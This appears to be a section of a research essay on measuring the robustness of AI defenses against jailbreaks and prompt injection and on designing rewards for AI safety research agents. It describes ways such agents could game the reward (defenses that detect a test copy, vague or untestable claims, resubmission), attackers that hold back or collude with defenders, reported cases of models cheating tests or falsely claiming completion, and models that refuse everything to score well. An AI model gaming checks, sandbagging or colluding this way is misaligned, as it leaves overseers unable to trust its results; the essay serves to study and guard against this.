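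Further work also affects the two kinds of result differently. A claimed gain over a baseline can grow or shrink, depending on which method is tuned. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve with more careful tuning, and might then regain their lead. A robustness figure can only stay the same or fall as testers add attacks, provided they keep the old ones. The AutoDojo attacker of Ma and colleagues sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, and in those cases a designer who replaced the fixed attack with AutoDojo would have reported a more robust defense without changing it.

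A claim that a defense improves on the undefended model is also a comparison, and a stronger attack can make the improvement look larger or smaller. On GPT-5 Mini, for example, Spotlighting appeared to add nothing under the fixed attack, which never succeeded even without it, but appeared to help under the search attack.

Researchers disagree about whether a stronger test corrects the earlier result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) re-tests several jailbreak defenses with attacks designed for them and calls the results "not a correction of the original papers", because the original tests were easier. Carlini and colleagues would treat the lower figure as replacing the higher one. The earlier figure can accurately record how a defense performed against one attack, but a claim of robustness based on it is wrong.

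Attacks differ from baselines most clearly in what a single result proves. A defense's designer claims that no attack within the threat model works, so one successful attack permanently refutes the claim for that version of the defense, and anyone with the same model can rerun the attack. A well-tuned baseline can also be rerun, but it refutes only a new method's claimed lead, which more tuning of that method may restore.

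A successful attack proves a weakness only if it runs on the real defense, as the SAP error showed, and stays within the threat model. In tests of unlearning, it must also not supply the answer. Success is harder to verify with language models because "harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text the user typed in, which produces harmful output but reveals no weakness. They also note that companies update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an attack that worked.

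A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. How much it proves depends on how often the attack breaks defenses that aren't robust. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 100 defenses are robust. A weak attack that breaks 20% of the other 90 leaves 82 survivors, of which 12% are robust. A strong attack that breaks 95% of the other 90 leaves 14 or 15 survivors, of which about 69% are robust. In practice, nobody knows these percentages. You can't get them from the attack's record against ordinary models either, because designers often keep changing a defense until the attack fails.

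## Designing a reward that requires strong attacks

Suppose a developer rewards a safety research agent (an AI agent that invents and tests safety methods) with one minus the attack success rate against the defense it submits. The agent has two defenses to choose from. The figures in this example are invented.

| Defense | Static attack succeeds | Reward | Adaptive attack succeeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
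| A | 1% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |
| B | 20% | 0.80 | 40% | 0.60 |

If the developer runs only the static attack, the agent gets more reward for submitting A, although an attacker who adapts to A almost always succeeds. If the developer runs the adaptive attack, the agent gets more reward for B. The choice of attack also affects what the agent works on. Under the static attack, an agent that builds on its highest-scoring attempts for two days, as the agents of Chen and colleagues did, would drop B early and spend its time refining A.

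Adding the adaptive attack to the test doesn't necessarily correct the ranking. If the average gives the static result weight $w$, A earns $0.99w+0.05(1-w)$ and B earns $0.80w+0.60(1-w)$, so A wins whenever $w$ is above about 0.74. With three static attacks that give similar results and one adaptive attack, all equally weighted, $w$ is 0.75 and A still wins, by 0.755 to 0.750. The developer can avoid this by counting a test case as broken if any attack breaks it. A then earns at most 0.05, and B earns between 0.40 and 0.60, depending on how much the attacks' successes overlap.

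The developer still needs a strong attack on a new defense, but the agent benefits if the attack is weak. The five designs below address this conflict in different ways, and in all of them someone other than the agent runs the attacks. Researchers have used versions of four of them to test defenses or train models, though apparently not yet to reward a research agent. Nobody seems to have tried the fifth, in which the developer takes back the reward if someone later breaks the defense.

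### Tuning the attacks to each defense

The developer keeps a collection of attacks, searches for the best settings of each one against each submitted defense, and gives that defense a reward of one minus the highest attack success rate found. Hossain and colleagues test fine-tuning safeguards this way. At their rate of 360 trials per model, testing 150 methods would take 54,000 trials.

The agent can still win by disrupting the search that the attacks rely on. Changing the step size does not help an attack whose gradient is zero, as image defenses with obfuscated gradients showed. The developer could have a coding agent rewrite the attack's algorithm for each defense, much as Panfilov and colleagues did for language models in general. Their results suggest that the coding agent should start with a good library of attacks. On one model, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full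 library of published attacks, but only got down to 2.12 when it started with a single attack and an internet connection. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03.

Random variation can make the reward too low or too high. If 40 attack settings were equally good and each measured success rate had a standard error of 3 points, the best would look about 6.5 points stronger than it really was, which is unfair to the defense. Rerunning the winning attack on fresh test cases removes this bias. Conversely, if the tuned attack finds a defense's weakness 90% of the time, an agent that submits the same defense 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it survive at least once. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried resubmitting unchanged methods. The developer should therefore save every attack that has ever worked and run it on all later submissions.

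### Requiring the attack to find a planted weakness

In this design, the developer plants a weakness in a copy of the defended model and runs the attack on the copy. The agent receives the reward only if the attack nearly always finds the planted weakness and then fails on the real defense. The design uses the planted-example test that Zimmermann and colleagues developed for image classifiers.

Requiring the attack to find a planted weakness also changes the agent's incentives. Under a simple reward, an agent gains if its defense happens to break the attack's search. Under this requirement, a broken search would probably miss the planted weakness too, and the agent would get no reward. The agent therefore has a reason to supply an attack that works on its own defense.

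For an image classifier, the test adds one more attack run and a small amount of training for each test image. Unusual defenses need their own version of the test. For a defense that combines the votes of several output layers, Zimmermann and colleagues trained several new ones, and for a defense that compares images with a stored prototype of each class, they reused two of the prototypes. They warn that adapting the test may be harder or even impossible for classifiers built on models that generate images. If agents cannot earn any reward for such defenses, they will presumably stop proposing them.

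There is no standard version of the test for language models. Deeb and Roger came closest when they planted invented birthdays in a model's early layers to check their attack on unlearning. To test prompt injection attacks, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the model to obey one kind of injected instruction. But a weakness added by fine-tuning may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

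An agent could game this reward by writing a defense that recognizes the modified copy and lets the attack through there. The developer should therefore plant the weakness after the agent has submitted its code, and check the code for anything that reacts to the change. Even without such a trick, a defense's natural weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted ones. Suppose an attack finds 60% of the planted weaknesses and breaks the real defense on 12% of cases. Dividing 12% by 60% to estimate a true success rate of 20% assumes that the real weaknesses are as easy to find as the planted ones. It is safer to give no reward when the attack misses many planted weaknesses.

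### Paying an agent to break the defense

The developer can also reward a second agent for every valid break. Several groups trained attacking and defending models together in 2026, and OpenAI's effort is the largest. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained to find prompt injections. Each round of training works as follows.

1. The system picks a task, one of several defending models, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email that the defender will read.
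2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender reveal a password.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits one attack.
4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text an outsider couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
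6. Training updates both models.

In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders became more robust, and faster, when trained against an attacker that kept learning than against a fixed one. OpenAI then trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios modeled on the 2025 public contest, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time.

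That figure probably overstates GPT-5.6's robustness. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red was an adaptive attacker because it could query GPT-5.6 during the test, but the paper reports no further training against the new model. On attacks, datasets and task types that OpenAI kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the time.

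Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used much smaller models and froze one side while they trained the other, in turns. *MAGIC* (2026) presents another game in which attacker and defender evolve together. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, tests the trained attacker against the original defender and the trained defender against the original attacker. This shows that each side has improved, but the trained attacker is stronger than the original and would be a better test of the defender's robustness. An appendix reports the other combinations.

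Attackers often end up using only a few kinds of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against one defender, it tended to rely on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several defenders with different strengths prevented this. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the variety of attacks shrink during training, and two published remedies did not help. A research agent could exploit such an attacker by blocking its most common attack and earning the full reward. Using several attackers and replaying old attacks would make this harder.

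*RvB* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) comes closer to rewarding research, because its defender changes a system instead of learning from examples. One agent attacks the system and reports what it found, another writes a fix, and they repeat this without any training. After five rounds, the fixes stopped 90% of attacks on a pharmacy program with ten chosen vulnerabilities. In a second experiment, the defender wrote rules for a jailbreak filter, which stopped only 45% of attacks. *RvB* tests this filter against the attacker's latest attempts, so 45% is probably a more accurate measure of a defense than the near-perfect scores common in tests with fixed attacks.

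What the attacker tells the defender also matters. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) argues that a defender who learns only that an agent failed does not learn which condition made the failure possible. Its attackers therefore record explanations that later experiments can refute. Gautam and colleagues similarly return each technique's success rate and the judges' reasons, but to the attacking agent. A developer who gives explanations to the defender should keep some attacks back for the final test, because the defender may otherwise fix only the cases it has read about.

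Other work trains only the attacker. *Trident* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to direct attacks on AI agents that defend computer networks. In one test environment, the model cut the defenders' reward by over 99%. The paper leaves training both sides together to future work.

### Scoring a curve over attack budgets

An attack's success rate depends on how long the attacker kept trying, so the developer can record the rate at several budgets and base the reward on the whole curve instead of a single number. The table gives invented success rates for the same attacker against two defenses.

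| Queries allowed | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 25% |

C would score better than D at every budget in a test that stopped at 100 queries. If the developer sets the reward to the average share of attacks that fail at the three budgets, C gets 0.66 and D gets 0.80.

Wallace and colleagues plot success against the number of queries, and Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted less often at the higher of two query limits. Measuring the whole curve takes little more work than measuring success at the largest query budget, because the developer can record when each long attack first succeeded. However, an attacker who knows he has only ten queries may use them differently from the first ten of a thousand, so this method can underestimate the success rate at small budgets.

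An agent would try to make its defense hold until just past the largest budget on the curve. It could also exploit how the developer measures the budget. If the limit is on compute, a defense that slows each query will look stronger. The designers of the 2018 resizing defense used this argument to dismiss a stronger attack. If the limit is on queries, the attacker's skill still matters. Wallace and colleagues tested the same attacking model with the same number of queries under two conditions. It succeeded more often when it could learn from each attempt before making the next than when its attempts were independent, and the difference grew with the budget.

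A flat curve can therefore mean that the defense is strong or that the attacker is bad at using more queries. The curve shows how robustness depends on the budget and lets an agent make a limited claim, such as resistance to 100 queries. It does not strengthen the attack, so the developer would have to combine it with one of the other designs.

### Taking payment back after a later break

The developer can also let the agent choose between a strong claim and a modest one, and penalize it if somebody later refutes the strong claim. Suppose a claim that a defense is robust earns 1 and an honest report that it helps only a little earns 0.3. If the strong claim is false, an attack exposes it with probability $q$. The agent then loses the 1 and pays a penalty $P$. The expected payoff of a false claim is

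$$(1-q)\cdot 1 - qP,$$

and the agent does better by being honest if this is below 0.3, which means

$$P > \frac{0.7-q}{q}.$$

With $q=0.2$, the penalty has to exceed 2.5. With $q=0.8$, the false claim earns 0.2 on average without a penalty, so none is needed. If the developer merely holds the payment back until the attacks are over, $P$ is zero, and this deters false claims only when $q$ is above 0.7.

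The calculation assumes that the agent knows its claim is false. More often it will be unsure. Suppose it thinks the defense is robust with probability $p$. Claiming robustness then earns, on average,

$$p+(1-p)\big[(1-q)-qP\big].$$

At $q=0.2$ and $P=2.5$, the bracketed term is 0.3, so an agent with only a 10% chance of being right would still gain by claiming robustness. The next table gives the penalty that deters an agent from claiming robustness when it knows the claim is false, and the much larger penalties needed to deter the claim unless the agent is at least 50% or 90% sure.

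| Chance of exposure | Deters a known falsehood | Requires 50% confidence | Requires 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 27 | 139 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 6 | 34 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 80% | none needed | 0.75 | 7.75 |

Large penalties can also punish true claims, because attacks on sound defenses sometimes appear to succeed. A judge may mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, or the tester may attack a faulty copy, as happened with SAP. At a penalty of 34, a 2% chance of being wrongly exposed reduces the expected payoff of a true claim to $1-0.02\times 35=0.3$. A truthful agent would then gain nothing by claiming that its defense is robust. Making exposure more likely is better than raising the penalty, and the most direct way is to run strong attacks immediately.

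False claims are a practical concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples.

An agent could reduce its risk of exposure without improving its defense. It could make claims too vague for any attack to clearly contradict, choose defenses that nobody bothers to attack, or submit more defenses than attackers can test. If attackers have time to test only 10 of 150 defenses, chosen at random, $q$ is at most 1 in 15, and the penalty needed to deter claims the agent knows are false rises to 9.5. The developer should require a complete threat model with every claim and pay for no more claims than attackers can test.

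Delay is the hardest practical problem. Some of the mistaken results in earlier sections went uncorrected for more than two years, and a developer cannot keep a training run open that long. A possible compromise is to attack each defense for a fixed period before assigning the reward, then use any later breaks to correct the scores used to train the next agent.

### Checks that every design needs

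All five designs need the same basic checks because an agent can often earn a high reward by damaging the system it is supposed to protect.

**Retained ability.** In the pharmacy experiment, Huang and colleagues separately counted the fixes that both stopped an attack and left the service working. A defender can break the service by, for example, deleting files that the program needs. The comparison system, in which agents cooperated instead of attacking one another, broke the service in up to 60% of cases. With adversarial feedback, the rate stayed at zero. The defenders in GPT-Red must also complete their original task, so they cannot win by stopping work whenever they see something suspicious.

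Ability tests cover only part of what a model can do. Hossain and colleagues ran most of their ability tests on a sample of 560 general-knowledge questions. When scores on these questions fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. General knowledge is therefore a useful quick check, but a developer should still test the other abilities before rewarding a final result.

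To discourage over-refusal, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward it for helping with them. If too few of the requests are harmless, a model that refuses everything can still score well. Suppose one model resists 80% of attacks and helps with 90% of harmless requests, while another refuses everything. If half the test consists of attacks and the developer averages the results, the first model scores 0.85 and the second 0.50. If 90% of the test consists of attacks, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.90. A minimum score on harmless requests, like the one Chen and colleagues set, rules out the model that refuses everything.

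**The reward needs a reliable judge**, because both the attacker and the defender can exploit a bad one. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because it could otherwise mislead the judge by switching languages. In an OpenAI test where the defender had to avoid symbols and emojis, an attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the answers counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Even widely used measures agree only moderately. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, increases in the harmfulness score they relied on correlated with increases on three other measures at between 0.54 and 0.71.

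Gautam and colleagues use three judges, which helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Goals that a program can check, such as getting an agent to send a file, are safer. When a language model has to judge the answer, people should check a sample of the successes before the developer rewards either side.

The reward should not credit attacks that supply the answer themselves. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers in long conversations often began to answer the harmful request themselves, so the researchers give no credit for attacker text that looks like an answer, such as text with code blocks or numbered lists. For unlearning, the attacker's training text should leave out the facts in the final test, as in Deeb and Roger's design.

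The rules for which attacks are valid also affect how strong the attacks are. If the research agent could help write these rules, it could have real attacks declared invalid. The developer should set the rules before seeing the defense and keep a record of every rejected attack.

### Attackers that hold back or cooperate with the defender

An attacking agent may fail because the defense is strong, because it lacks skill, or because it is not trying. The developer can test for the last two by secretly including defenses with known weaknesses. With ten such defenses, an attacker able to break each one 95% of the time would break at least eight 99% of the time. An attacker that deliberately failed half the time would reach eight only about 5% of the time. This works only if the attacker can't tell which defenses are the tests, since a dishonest attacker would try hard on those alone.

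The reward can also encourage the two agents to cooperate. Suppose the defender gets a reward of 1 if its defense survives, and the attacker gets a reward of $b$ if it breaks the defense. If $b$ is less than 1, their combined reward is higher when the attacker lets a weak defense stand. If $b$ is greater than 1, it is higher when the defender deliberately leaves a hole for the attacker to find. If $b$ equals 1, neither arrangement raises their combined reward. The agents could try to maximize that total if they were copies of the same model, or if they interacted repeatedly and could return favors.

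*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has a single model play both attacker and defender. A judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the rating determines two rewards that add up to a fixed total, so one role can gain only if the other loses. The two roles therefore gain nothing jointly by cheating, but an agent that cared only about the total would also have no reason to attack hard. Training can avoid this by crediting each role only with its own reward, though this may not be enough for agents that remember earlier rounds and can plan.

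This work on joint training contains no evidence of deliberate collusion. The closest example is the GPT-5.5 agent in Panfilov and colleagues' work that tried to build on another agent's solutions, which shows that separate runs are not necessarily isolated. A developer should keep the attacker's and defender's files apart and have a second attacker, preferably built on another company's model, test the defenses that the first failed to break.

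Attackers and defenders can also share blind spots without cooperating. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training data will make correlated mistakes. An attacker built on the same model as the research agent may overlook the same weaknesses.

### Training on the tests, refusals and expense

Agents can legitimately train their defenses against attacks, but the reward should not depend on those same attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each type of task, and all the data for one type, agentic coding. Even when the test attacks are held out, a research agent that submits 150 methods will learn something from every score. The developer could use one set of attacks for these interim scores and tune a different family of attacks against the few defenses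 that the agent finally submits for the reward.

Some attacker models refuse to write attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that reasoning models trained for safety often recognize that they are writing an attack and censor themselves, so the team gave one such model a separate reward for committing to the task. In the controlled experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker. Removing refusals is not enough, though, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that uncensored models still have to learn how to exploit a defender. A model that attacks without hesitation is also dangerous to release, so only a few organizations may be able to run the strongest version of this test. With any attacker, a refusal should count as a missing result, because otherwise a defense could earn the full reward against an attacker that never tried.

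Strong attacks take a lot of compute, but the developer does not have to run them on every defense. An attack can only lower a defense's reward, so the score after a quick attack is an upper bound on the final score. The developer can drop a defense as soon as its score falls below that of the best fully tested defense. Suppose there are 150 defenses, a quick attack takes 0.1 GPU-hours, and a full set of adaptive attacks takes 20. Testing every defense fully would take 3,000 GPU-hours. If the quick attack eliminates 120 defenses, the total falls to 615 GPU-hours.

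The rule for dropping a defense has to use the upper bound, not an arbitrary pass mark. In the example at the start of this section, a developer who required less than 5% success under the static attack would have discarded B and kept A. With the upper bound, the developer would test both under the adaptive attack, and B would do better. The rule also saves less when most defenses stop the static attack, and agents will soon learn to build defenses that do.

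### Goals without a clear test of success

All these designs require someone who can recognize a successful attack. That is usually possible for a misread image or a stolen file, but not for the questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, such as whether a very capable model has hidden aims. An attacker cannot earn a bounty for exposing a false safety claim if nobody can tell that the claim is false.

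Planted weaknesses are the easiest design to adapt, because the developer knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. They also suggest practicing on tasks that only experts can judge, or on research problems whose solutions were published after the model's training cutoff. These are only proposals, and finding planted errors would not show that reviewers can find the errors an agent makes on its own.

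Penalties adapt worst because the penalty needed to deter a false claim grows without limit as the chance of exposure approaches zero. Bowkis and colleagues add that, with a sufficiently advanced model, the first clear sign of a mistaken safety claim could be a catastrophe, and by then it would be too late to correct anyone's reward.
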